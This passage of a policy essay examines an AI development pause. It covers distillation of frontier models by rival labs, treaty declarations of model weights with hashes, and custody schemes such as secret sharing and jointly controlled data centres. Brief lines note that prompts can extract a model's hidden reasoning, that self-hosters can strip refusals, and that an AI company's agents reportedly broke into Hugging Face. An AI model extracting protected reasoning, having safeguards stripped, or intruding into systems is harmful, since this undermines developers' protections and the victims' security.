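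Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that open models sometimes lack closed models' ability to generalise. Clark has a commercial interest in this claim because Anthropic sells closed models, but the PortBench result points the same way. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. The lag in months can therefore stay about the same while open models become much more useful.

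Some of the errors exaggerate the gap. People who run private tests often access open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower the models' scores. AISI also did little to get the best performance from the open models it tested.

For a pause, open models should be compared with the best weights that exist, including those that companies use only internally, because the agreement would start from those. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that these are well ahead of released models. The published lags also give only the age of the closed model that today's open models match. Nobody can yet measure how long open developers will need to match today's best closed model.

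### How distillation works without the weights

In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of prompts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes four uses of the stronger model. It can supply training examples, show step-by-step reasoning for the weaker model to imitate, remove errors from existing data, and grade the weaker model's attempts at a task. The grades serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Grading matters most for long jobs, such as translating a large program into another programming language, where only a capable model can tell whether the result works.

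Distilling a model requires an account but no access to the weights. Capping outgoing data or sealing the server room protects the weights, but it doesn't prevent distillation, which uses the answers the company sells. To make distillation harder, developers can hide the model's reasoning and block suspicious customers, though CNAS notes that prompts can sometimes get a model to reveal it.

Distillation transfers skills that are visible in the teacher model's text, such as programming, mathematical reasoning and tool use. It does not transfer the teacher's weights or its responses to questions it was not asked. A developer using distillation also needs a good pre-trained model of its own and enough chips to train it further. A student model that only imitates its teacher tends to get closer to the teacher's ability without exceeding it. Training on graded attempts is less limited in this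 way, because the student learns from its own successes.

In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier, but cannot give it equal or better models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that reliance on distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 failed at the hardest exploits. This is plausible, but it cannot be confirmed from the test scores.

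The alleged volumes are large. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that these amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of example solutions to train R1. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, another Washington think tank, adds Alibaba and raises the total to at least 44.8 million exchanges through roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP notes that nobody outside Anthropic has verified the company's counts.

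### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The US government has adopted the companies' accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They describe companies sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers and routing requests through "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that disguise where a request comes from. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

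The companies accused of distilling American models can argue that distillation is a standard technique, which the American agencies themselves call legitimate and useful. OpenAI sells tools for distilling its models, and the Allen Institute used distillation to build its open model Olmo 3. OpenAI and Anthropic object to distillation without permission. Their terms restrict using their models to build competitors, and they allege that customers used false identities to get around this. Breaking a company's terms is a less serious charge than stealing its weights, and it would be hard to persuade China to accept a treaty that treated the two alike.

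It is hard to measure how much distillation helps. The American agencies say that it significantly shortens the companies' development times and lowers their training costs. Wang Xiang, a researcher at China's Fudan University whom CNAS quotes, has urged Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS takes to mean distillation. CNAS argues that well-run companies would be unlikely to invest so much in distillation if it didn't help. But it also explains that a clean test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do better on practical science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles, which is consistent with heavy distillation but equally consistent with a decision to use scarce chips for useful skills.

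SCSP likewise accepts that convergence does not show what caused it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers the simpler explanation for that model that Z.ai is very good at building models and has worked on this series since 2021. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also credits Chinese developers' talent, but argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing loopholes in its chip controls. The forecast does not estimate the effect of stopping distillation alone, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures.

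On the public evidence, distillation is probably one of several factors in how quickly open models catch up. But even a modest effect would matter to a pause, because distillation is one of the few routes to the frontier that a developer can close without inspecting anyone else's data centre.

### What published weights change about a pause

Once a model's weights are published, anyone can use its capabilities, and no later agreement can reverse that. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, and that nothing can reliably stop existing copies from spreading. The MIRI draft therefore lets people keep running such models. Only controls on chips might limit their use.

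Open-weight models are already highly capable. According to a study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If a government considers that level of ability too dangerous to let escape, securing weights can no longer contain it.

A pause can stop open models from improving, but only if it binds the developers who are behind. If it only banned models better than the current best, open developers could lawfully catch up and publish their weights. Within a year or so, the guarded weights might be worth little to a thief, and securing them would then matter little. The MIRI draft avoids this by setting its training compute limit far below the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train,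 nearly six times what the draft would allow.

Once the followers have stopped too, a stolen frontier model no longer becomes obsolete in a few months, and securing closed weights matters more the larger the gap between the floor and the frontier. The table uses Gan's model to estimate roughly how much more. It keeps Gan's assumption that the follower has limited chips and staff, and changes only how far behind the follower's first model is. The figures for three and nine months are approximate.

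| Model the violator starts from | Months to reach the frozen frontier | When the pause stops being worth its monitoring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen frontier model | 0 | Immediately |
| Three months behind | About 9 | About month 9 |
| Six months behind (Gan's case) | 12 | Month 18.9 |
| Nine months behind | About 14 | About month 24 |

A published model three months behind the frontier therefore halves the life of Gan's agreement. But inspectors still start with about nine months of warning, whereas a theft leaves them none. This assumes that a violator becomes dangerous only by matching the frontier. If the published models are already dangerous, securing the closed ones cannot prevent that danger.

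A company or government that expected a ban on publishing weights could release its best model the week before, so negotiators would need an interim freeze on releases while they talked. Destroying closed weights would also have limited benefit, because the published models would remain.

### Would withdrawing public access stop distillation?

A developer that stops offering its best model to the public immediately prevents competitors from collecting new answers to train on. This would probably delay them only modestly. In Gan's analysis, halving the total spread of knowledge, including through published papers and staff who change jobs, delays the follower by only about three months.

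Rivals can keep the answers they have already collected, which are files just as weights are. Four hundred billion tokens of text take up about 1.6 terabytes, roughly as much as Kimi K3's weights. The MIRI draft's post-training limit would let a developer train a model like Kimi K3 on about 160 billion tokens, which is more than the low estimate of what the three companies allegedly collected from Claude. So a developer could buy answers before a pause and lawfully train on them once it began, unless negotiators wrote a rule against it.

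Withdrawing access would also lose the agreement some support, because continued use of existing AI services is one of the things the MIRI draft offers its members. Screening customers is milder, but it can miss distillation. CNAS explains that when customers reach a model through a cloud company, that company's privacy promises can keep the developer from seeing their requests. Services that combine many developers' models hide even more from each developer. A better compromise might be to leave older models on sale and withhold only those well above the published floor, since distillers could gain the most from them.

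### Should an agreement restrict open release?

In his July statement, Amodei opposes banning open weights as a category. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would not hinder criminals, who can download them anyway, and that models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He would instead require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be global, and he thinks China might agree because AI-designed biological weapons threaten it too. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, so it would gain from a test that open developers find harder to pass. Still, a rule based on measured danger is easier to defend than one based on how a company distributes its product. Testers would also have to examine modified copies, because users who host a model themselves can remove its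 refusals, as CAISI warns.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, which is a good example for defenders of open models. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, replies that hospitals can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Amodei has a similar worry about biology, where defending against an attack made with widely available materials might take years.

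The case for openness is stronger when it is about who holds power. AISI, which warns that release is irreversible, also says that open models let people keep their data private and rely on a system that no supplier can alter or withdraw. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster building Māori speech models that no company had a commercial reason to make. During a long halt with no new open releases, only a handful of companies and governments would have the best models, and countries outside that group would have good reason to object.

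China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan called for cross-border open-source communities and wider sharing of basic AI resources, but Chinese companies have become somewhat more cautious about their strongest models. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*) and in the meantime gave access only to selected security partners (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). By October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model for hacking. In May, Anthropic thought Chinese developers were starting to keep their best models private, but Moonshot has since published Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

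China's best argument against a ban on releasing weights is that it would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. Chinese companies lack the chips to serve users worldwide from their own data centres, so publishing weights is one of their main ways to win users abroad, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to their models. China could reasonably ask for guaranteed access to American frontier models in return, but every account that provided this access could also be used to distill those models.

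## Could states declare the weights they hold?

States could declare their model weights to each other, as they have declared missiles and chemical weapons. Inspectors could then check that a declared file is the model its owner says it is. They would find it much harder to confirm that nobody had kept another copy, because a copy fits on a drive or two and uses no power until someone runs it.

MIRI proposes less specific disclosures as an early step towards its treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Each year, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other the purpose and capabilities of their "high-consequence AI systems", the hardware that runs them, and the locations and capacities of data centres. The disclosures would exclude model weights and algorithms, although a fuller declaration could identify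 the weights without handing them over.

### What an inventory would contain

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a registry that records each model's creator, test results, fingerprint and total training computation. The total includes the computation used to train any earlier models that went into the model. Otherwise a developer could slightly modify a huge model and declare only the computation used for the modification. To support a pause, the registry would also have to cover copies of the weights and access to them.

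| Entry | Why treaty partners would want it | How they could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Size and training computation | Shows which models the agreement covers | Compare with chip records |
| Checkpoints and fine-tuned versions | These may be nearly as capable as the final model | Compare with training logs |
| Storage sites and number of copies | Shows what needs guarding | Visit the declared sites |
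| People and systems with access | Shows who could have made a copy | Access logs and interviews |
| Cryptographic fingerprint | Identifies the exact file | Recalculate it from the file |

Negotiators would have to decide what counts as a copy. Developers save checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) throughout training, and one from the final week would be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model. A compressed version is a different file with much the same abilities. Copies in a busy data centre are created and deleted as servers restart, so declaring the permanent storage sites and the facilities allowed to load the model would be more practical than keeping a running count. Listing copies of open-weight models would serve little purpose.

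### How a hash commits a party to a file

The fingerprint would be a hash, a short value that a standard procedure calculates from a file. One common procedure, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. For a toy model with one weight, stored as the digit 1, the SHA-256 hash begins 6b86b273. Changing the weight to 2 changes the whole hash, which then begins d4735e3a.

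The procedure reads the file in blocks of 64 bytes. It scrambles the first block with a fixed starting value, scrambles the result with the second block, and continues to the end of the file. Kimi K3's file has about 24 billion blocks. Changing one weight changes the result for its block, and that result feeds into every later step. Two different files could in theory share a hash, but there are about 10⁷⁷ possible values and nobody has found a matching pair.

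A state that gives its partners a hash today is therefore committed to one file. If it has to produce the model in five years, they can recalculate the hash and see whether it has substituted a weaker model. They can learn almost nothing about the weights from the hash itself, because the only practical way to recover the file is to guess its contents and check whether the hashes match. Guessing would work for the toy model, which has ten possible digits, but not for one with trillions of weights. It would also work for a published model, which anyone can download and hash. A state that wanted to hide which published model it was using would have to add a secret random number to the file before hashing it.

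A state could also hash its whole list of hashes and hand over only the resulting value. It could later reveal one entry and prove that the entry was on the original list, without showing the others.

Hashes are less useful for recognising stolen models, because a thief who changes one weight has a file with a new hash and the same abilities. An ordinary hash can only confirm that two files are identical. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a more flexible fingerprint, which the developer records repeatedly during training. It is designed to let a verifier later link any checkpoint to that record geometrically.

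### Is the declared file the model that runs?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, distinguishes between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its framework for AI on the same distinction. Correctness is easier to check because inspectors have a specific claim to test.

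One method uses confidential computing, the protected hardware described earlier. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the hardware hashes the weights once at startup and signs the hash with a private key. The signature also covers a random number from the verifier, so the operator cannot reuse an old signature. If the hash matches the declared one, the verifier knows which model is running. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar comparison for safety tests, to stop a state from submitting one model for testing and deploying another.

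All of this depends on the key staying inside the chip. An operator who extracts it can sign anything, and Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions of the technology. Harack and colleagues suggest a check that relies less on the key. The verifier would send a surprise calculation that a chip could finish in time only if the declared weights were already in its memory. They have in mind a limit of about 50 milliseconds, whereas loading a model takes at least seconds. Sending the challenge to every declared chip at once would prevent one chip from doing the calculation for another. Nobody has yet designed a suitable calculation.

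Inspectors could also take a sample of recorded requests, run them through the declared file on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results with the recorded answers. The two can differ slightly even when the operator is honest, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Baker and colleagues think operators can remove these differences by recording the random choices, repeating requests in their original batches, and using whole-number arithmetic. Checking correctness therefore looks like a hard engineering problem that a few years of serious work could solve.

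### Is there another copy?

A state can prove that it has a model by running it, but to prove that it has no others, it would have to account for everywhere it might have hidden one. Harack and colleagues explain that the chip accounting used to check a cap on training can partly avoid this problem, because it limits how much computing power is left for secret activities.

Suppose a state has had 200,000 H100s for a year. At a quarter of their rated 16-bit speed, the chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough to train three models like Grok 4. If declared work accounts for 90 percent of that, the remaining 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is too little to train a fourth, but still more than 150 times the MIRI draft's training limit. Experiments make the accounting harder, because final training runs use only a small part of a developer's research computing and a state could hide a secret model's training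 in the rest. For models trained before the agreement, inspectors would also need records of chip use from a time when nobody was keeping them for that purpose.

Even perfect accounting would reveal only a model left out of a state's declaration, not a second copy of a declared one, because copying a file takes no training. Baker and colleagues list stored data among the resources that are not easy to account for because their physical footprint is so small, and they limit their framework to activities that use thousands of chips for months.

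Other evidence can help with copies, though none of it is conclusive.

- **Chip locations.** *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checking where a chip is by timing its responses to trusted servers. This could help inspectors find places where someone might run a hidden copy. But the MIRI draft's authors think intelligence services can probably find data centres only down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a single server can run Kimi K3.
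- **Logs.** A storage system can record every time someone reads the full weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a cluster's network traffic and keeps evidence for later checks. Such a record might expose a transfer of several terabytes, but not one that happened before the device was installed or one that left on a drive in someone's bag.
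- **Interviews and whistleblowers.** Inspectors could show employees the entries for models they worked on and ask what is missing. Baker and colleagues recommend regular meetings in person, so that an employer cannot easily keep staff away from inspectors.
- **Intelligence.** The IAEA has often learned of violations from national spy agencies. An agency might intercept a message about a hidden copy without ever finding the file.

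Reports from insiders are most useful for detecting violations that require many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4. If a secret project had that many people, and each had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 99.7 percent. If only three people copied a file, the chance would be 6 percent, and probably lower because a government would choose them for their loyalty.

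The most promising technical answer is to make extra copies of the weights useless. Baker and colleagues suggest that future chips or network devices might keep a model's weights encrypted so that only other monitored chips could decrypt them. Partners would then care less about how many encrypted copies existed. This would work best for models encrypted this way since training began, because encrypting a model later would not affect readable copies that someone had already taken.

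### What do governments ask companies to report?

When a company declares its weights to its own government, the government can search the company's offices, compel its staff to testify and prosecute its managers for lying. A treaty partner can do none of this when a rival government declares its weights, and that government may itself be hiding a copy. National reporting would still help a treaty. Baker and colleagues point out that a host government should notice a company's violation before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one would suggest that it was involved.

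The United States briefly had a requirement of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers of the most powerful models to report who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and digital measures protected them. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

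California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A developer would have no duty under this law to report that a foreign state had stolen its best model if nobody was hurt. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

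The European Union goes further. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP. It must also document the model's size and training computation and protect the model adequately. A voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commits companies to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and to make first reports of serious security breaches, including stolen weights, within five days. The registry would contain much of the information a treaty inventory needs, but it stays with the company, and the Act does not cover models used only for military or national security purposes.

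China's 2023 rules on generative AI focus on services for the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. The rules exempt models that a developer has not offered to the public in China, although a treaty would most need to cover these models. They also do not require developers to report where weights are stored.

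### Missiles, chemical weapons and Syria

Arms control treaties often begin with a baseline declaration, a statement of what each party has on the first day. Under START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, the two sides exchanged figures for their missiles, launchers and bombers and updated them every six months. The MIRI draft notes that a classified side agreement covered coordinates and site diagrams, and that inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

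These declarations did not have to be perfect. Each side could keep up to 6,000 warheads, so a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance, and satellites had a fair chance of spotting a large hidden force. But a single hidden copy of a frontier model can do everything the declared copies can.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer comparison because it aims to eliminate the weapons entirely. A new member has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons, including their locations and quantities. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The declared stock had been destroyed by January 2016, but inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the convention's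 inspectorate held the Syrian government responsible. After the government fell in December 2024, the inspectorate said that more than 100 other sites might have been involved in the programme.

Syria's declaration was false, but it still led to the destruction of a large stock of chemical weapons that could have killed many people. An incomplete declaration of weights would achieve less, because destroying 99 of 100 copies leaves the model's abilities intact. The inspectors in Syria also had physical evidence, such as traces of nerve agent chemicals at sites where Syria had declared no work on them, whereas a hidden drive leaves no such traces.

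### What are the risks of making a list?

A thief could use an inventory to learn which models exist, where they are and whom to bribe. Baker and colleagues are not very worried about declaring data centres, and note that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the risk of attack. That precedent is only partly reassuring for weights, because a missile base's coordinates are mainly useful in a war, while a spy could use a list of storage sites and staff at any time.

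Treaty partners do not need all of this information at once. A government could keep the names of people with access secret and share only the number. It could also keep the detailed list, give its partners a hash of it, and reveal individual entries when inspectors asked. A central database of every country's weights would make inspectors' work easier, but it would also be an attractive target for attackers.

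Companies would worry about revealing commercial secrets. Most keep even their models' sizes private, and a list of checkpoints and fine-tuned versions could show competitors what they were working on. Hashes avoid most of this problem. For the other figures, partners could accept broad ranges, as long as the ranges showed which models were above the treaty's threshold.

Military models would be harder to declare. If the agreement exempted them, a government could move a commercial model onto a classified network and leave that copy off the list. If it included them, armed forces would probably refuse to say what they had. Harack and colleagues discuss a compromise for AI in weapons, in which a military commits to hashes of its records now and reveals the contents later, perhaps after a conflict. Governments could declare military models in the same way, using sealed entries. Partners would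 know that a government could not rewrite its entry, but they would have to trust the contents until the entry was opened.

If a state declared a model it had already stolen, that would amount to a confession, particularly if the model's hash matched an entry on the victim's list. To get an honest baseline, negotiators might have to promise not to punish thefts from before the agreement. The victim would find this hard to accept, but without such a promise the thief would have a strong reason to leave out the copy that others most needed to know about.

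### What is an incomplete inventory good for?

An inventory would make an undeclared copy a violation in itself. If a government were caught with an extra copy, its partners would only have to show that the file was above the threshold and not on the list. Without an inventory, the government could call the copy a forgotten backup, and its partners would have to prove that it meant to break the pause. A state could still blame a careless engineer for an omission, so it should have a short period at the start to correct honest mistakes. Syria's many amendments to its chemical weapons declaration suggest that this period should end on a fixed date.

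The list would also help with ordinary security. Governments could see which holders had weak defences and which copies nobody needed. After a theft, investigators would know where the weights had been held and who had access to them. Many losses would involve no bad faith by a government, and declarations are most likely to be honest in those cases.

I would therefore start by having companies report to their own governments, using something like the European code's registry. Once those reports were reliable, I would have governments exchange hashes and site counts. But no government should assume the list is complete when it calculates breakout time. Until it has better evidence, it should assume that any rival that has ever had a readable copy of a model may still have one.

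## Could weights be placed in international custody?

A state that has declared its best models could go further and put them under the control of several countries. Engineers could build sealed storage for weights with existing tools, but a data centre that runs models under joint control would be much harder to build. In either case, custody protects a pause only if the depositing state erases its other copies, and its partners cannot fully check that it has. The strongest reason for custody is that a government may be more willing to erase its copies if it can get the model back.

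The table compares three designs. A real agreement could combine them.

| | Sealed storage | Shared keys | Joint data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | None until release | None until enough key holders agree | Runs for approved users, who receive outputs only |
| Site | A vault, preferably in a neutral state | Keys in several countries, encrypted file anywhere | A large, well-powered site in a neutral state |
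| Staff | Guards and a few technicians | A few officers in each country | Operators, guards and inspectors from several parties |
| Hardware both sides must trust | One machine, at deposit and release | One machine, to create and rejoin the key | Chips, network and sensors, all the time |
| Encryption | Must last as long as the pause | Must last as long as the pause, unless the holders split the weights themselves | Protects stored copies, but chips normally need readable weights |
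| Rule for release | Conditions written into the treaty | A set number of key holders | Approval of users and uses, with no release of the file |
| Rule for deadlock | Stays sealed until a fixed review date | Stays locked until a fixed review date | Stops running, with a sealed backup elsewhere |

### Sealed storage

The depositor first has to show that it is handing over the real model, because an encrypted file of random numbers looks much the same. Inspectors could hash the file, compare the hash with the depositor's declaration, and test the model with their own questions on a machine with no outside connections. The depositor would then encrypt the file with its own key, and its partner would encrypt the result with another, so that opening it required both keys. The partner would have to watch the depositor encrypt the file to be sure it was the one the inspectors had tested.

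Guards, cameras and tamper-evident seals would protect the drives. *Proof of retention*, an essay on preserving retired models, describes a way to check that a file is still stored. The holder regularly publishes a short mathematical proof that the file matches a fingerprint registered at the start, without revealing anything about its contents. The essay estimates that storing a model of several terabytes, with redundancy, costs about $10,000 over thirty years.

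Deciding when to open the vault is harder. The treaty could allow release on a set date, once a safety standard is met, or in an emergency such as an attack using an escaped copy of the same model. The rule for deadlock matters just as much. If the file stays sealed unless every party agrees to release it, any party can effectively destroy it by always voting no. If a deadlock returns the file to the depositor, the depositor has a reason to cause one. One compromise would keep the file sealed until a fixed review date, when an arbitrator chosen in advance would order its return, its deletion or a further period of custody.

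### Splitting a key among five countries

Threshold secret sharing divides a key so that a set number of holders can recover it, but any smaller group learns nothing about it. Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented it independently in 1979.

Suppose that five countries share a key, any three can recover it, and the key is the number 12. The arithmetic wraps round like a clock with 17 hours, numbered 0 to 16, so 20 counts as 3. Whoever creates the shares picks two random numbers, here 3 and 1, and gives holder number x

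share = 12 + 3x + 1x².

After wrapping, the five shares are 16, 5, 13, 6 and 1. To recover the key, holders 1, 2 and 3 calculate

3 × 16 − 3 × 5 + 13 = 46,

which wraps round to 12. Other groups of three use different multipliers. If only holders 1 and 2 cooperate, they get 33 plus a third share they do not know. That share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different key. All 17 keys remain equally likely, so the two have learned nothing. Real systems do the same arithmetic with a far larger number in place of 17.

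This eases the weakest-link problem, because a thief has to steal shares from three holders and also find the encrypted file. If each holder has an independent 5 percent chance per year of losing its share, the chance that three or more lose theirs in the same year is about 0.1 percent. But a thief can keep stolen shares from year to year, so the chance that three or more are lost over ten years is 32 percent. The holders can make stolen shares useless by jointly replacing all the shares each year, without changing the key, and destroying the old ones. This lowers the ten-year chance of a successful theft to about 1 percent.

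A thief could copy the encrypted file and wait for a way to break it. The holders could guard against this by splitting the weights themselves instead of the key, because two shares would reveal nothing, no matter how much code-breaking improved. Each share would be as large as the model, so five shares of Kimi K3 would take up 7.8 terabytes.

Under a simple three-of-five rule, the other three countries could open the file without the United States or China, and neither is likely to accept that. Negotiators could instead require the American and Chinese shares plus one from a neutral holder, which would give both the United States and China a veto.

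Secret sharing protects a model only in storage. Once three holders combine their shares of the key, whoever controls the machine can copy the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes ways to avoid this by computing on split or encrypted weights, so that a model runs only if all the parties take part. These methods are slow. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, reports that a three-party system took about five minutes per token to run a 7-billion-parameter model. The system also relied on all three parties following the rules. If the time grew in proportion to active parameters, Kimi K3 would need about 75 minutes per token, and a 500-token answer would take almost 26 days.

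Computing on encrypted data with a single server is also slow. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) cut the time per token for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, from 4,715 seconds to 544 on one H100. Their method hides the user's prompt, whereas custody would have to hide the weights. For now, a frontier model under custody has to run on readable weights inside a guarded building.

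### A data centre that several parties control

Harack and colleagues propose a "neutral mutually verified data center", which a third country or an international institution would control. Normally, nothing could enter or leave unless both sides agreed. The data center would mainly be used to check compliance with AI agreements, but Harack and colleagues suggest that it could also train models or run them for users.

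Baker and colleagues explain how two rivals might share such a building. The side whose secrets are inside controls an outer room, where its guards search departing staff and block unauthorised cables and radio signals, so it can trust that its secrets stay inside. The other side can trust the results because it supplies, secures and operates the computers in the inner room. A bribed guard could still let secrets out, but states already run that risk in their own data centres.

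Baker and colleagues designed this arrangement for tests with very short answers, such as "pass" or "fail". People using a model would receive far more data, which could hide stolen weights. Limiting the number of users would keep this risk manageable. A token carries at most about 17 bits, so if 1,000 researchers each received 50,000 tokens a day, extracting Kimi K3's file would take about 40 years, even if the answers contained nothing but stolen weights. A service for hundreds of millions of people would offer much less protection.

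Several depositors could share the site, but each would want a say over the outer room, and no single country could supply chips that all the others trusted. Security features built into chips do not yet solve this trust problem. Baker and colleagues cite a 2020 case in which a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. They note that engineers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture.

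*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a design that doesn't need chips both sides trust. Powerful chips do the heavy computation, while simple devices trusted by each side check the results and control what comes out. The design also relies on guards and physical inspection, and it must handle ambiguous alarms, because a failed check could mean either cheating or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray.

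False alarms would be particularly harmful if each party could wipe the machines on its own. Harack and colleagues expect that the parties might want this right in case someone attacks the building. One party could then destroy the model by mistake or out of spite. A backup split into shares and stored elsewhere would make the loss temporary.

Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they also say that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution and that letting rivals verify the building makes these problems harder. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order" and want work on it to begin early. RAND's design for an SL5 inference facility is encouraging, but it assumes a single trusted operator, which is an easier starting point than two rivals.

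### Do plans for joint AI projects cover the weights?

Plans for multinational AI projects are mostly about building new models. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note labelled as work in progress, comes closest to custody. It proposes a coalition led by the United States to develop AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The weights would be encrypted and split among the founding members, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them, "if technically feasible". Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches in the data centres.

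These measures are meant to stop the United States, which would host half the computing power, from seizing the project. With the nine suggested founders, any six could decrypt the weights and any four could block decryption. But the voting rules require two thirds of the votes to release weights, and the United States would have 52 percent, which gives it a legal veto. Unless its share of the key were essential, though, six other founders could still decrypt the model without it. China could join later but would not be a founder, so the scheme would need considerable changes to support a pause between the United States and China.

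The proposal takes its structure from Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat shared all its technical information with members, but a comment on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* suggests that an AI version could hold back the weights and give founders only encrypted pieces.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies train a frontier model on a shared cluster secure enough to resist state espionage. Users could then access the model over a network, which would keep the weights in custody. Alternatively, the project could transfer the model to licensed organisations in member countries. Members may want this because local copies respond faster, but it would create more places from which the weights could be stolen.

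*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that middle powers pool data, research and perhaps pre-training. Several governments would then have a claim to the same weights, and would need to agree before training began on who could keep or run them.

### The copy that stays behind

On 28 December 2015, a ship left Iran for Russia carrying about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, as part of that year's nuclear deal. John Kerry, then US secretary of state, said the shipment more than tripled the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, which had been two to three months. Iran could no longer use that uranium and would have had to enrich more to replace it. Iran rebuilt its stock after the United States left the deal in 2018, but inspectors could watch the stock grow, and it passed the deal's 300-kilogram limit only in July 2019.

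Shipping uranium to another country removes it from its old site, but sending a weight file only creates a copy, and the original has to be deleted separately. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a similar distinction for published models. It compares them to the encryption software that the United States failed to contain in the 1990s, and argues that export controls work better on objects that governments can trace.

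Custody without deletion can make theft more likely. Suppose ten sites hold a model and each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of having it stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 9.6 percent. Adding a well-guarded vault with a 0.5 percent risk raises that chance to 10 percent. If the owner then erases all ten original copies, the chance falls to 0.5 percent, or to about 1.5 percent if one forgotten backup survives. Almost all the benefit comes from erasing the originals, and an honest owner can get most of that benefit even if some copies are missed.

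Custody does little against an owner that cheats, because a state with a hidden copy can run it at any time, regardless of the vault's locks and voting rules. Custody can, however, reduce the temptation to keep a hidden copy. A government that expects to get its model back on fair terms has less reason to keep one than a government whose model is about to be permanently deleted. The temptation returns if a government suspects that a rival will block its model's release.

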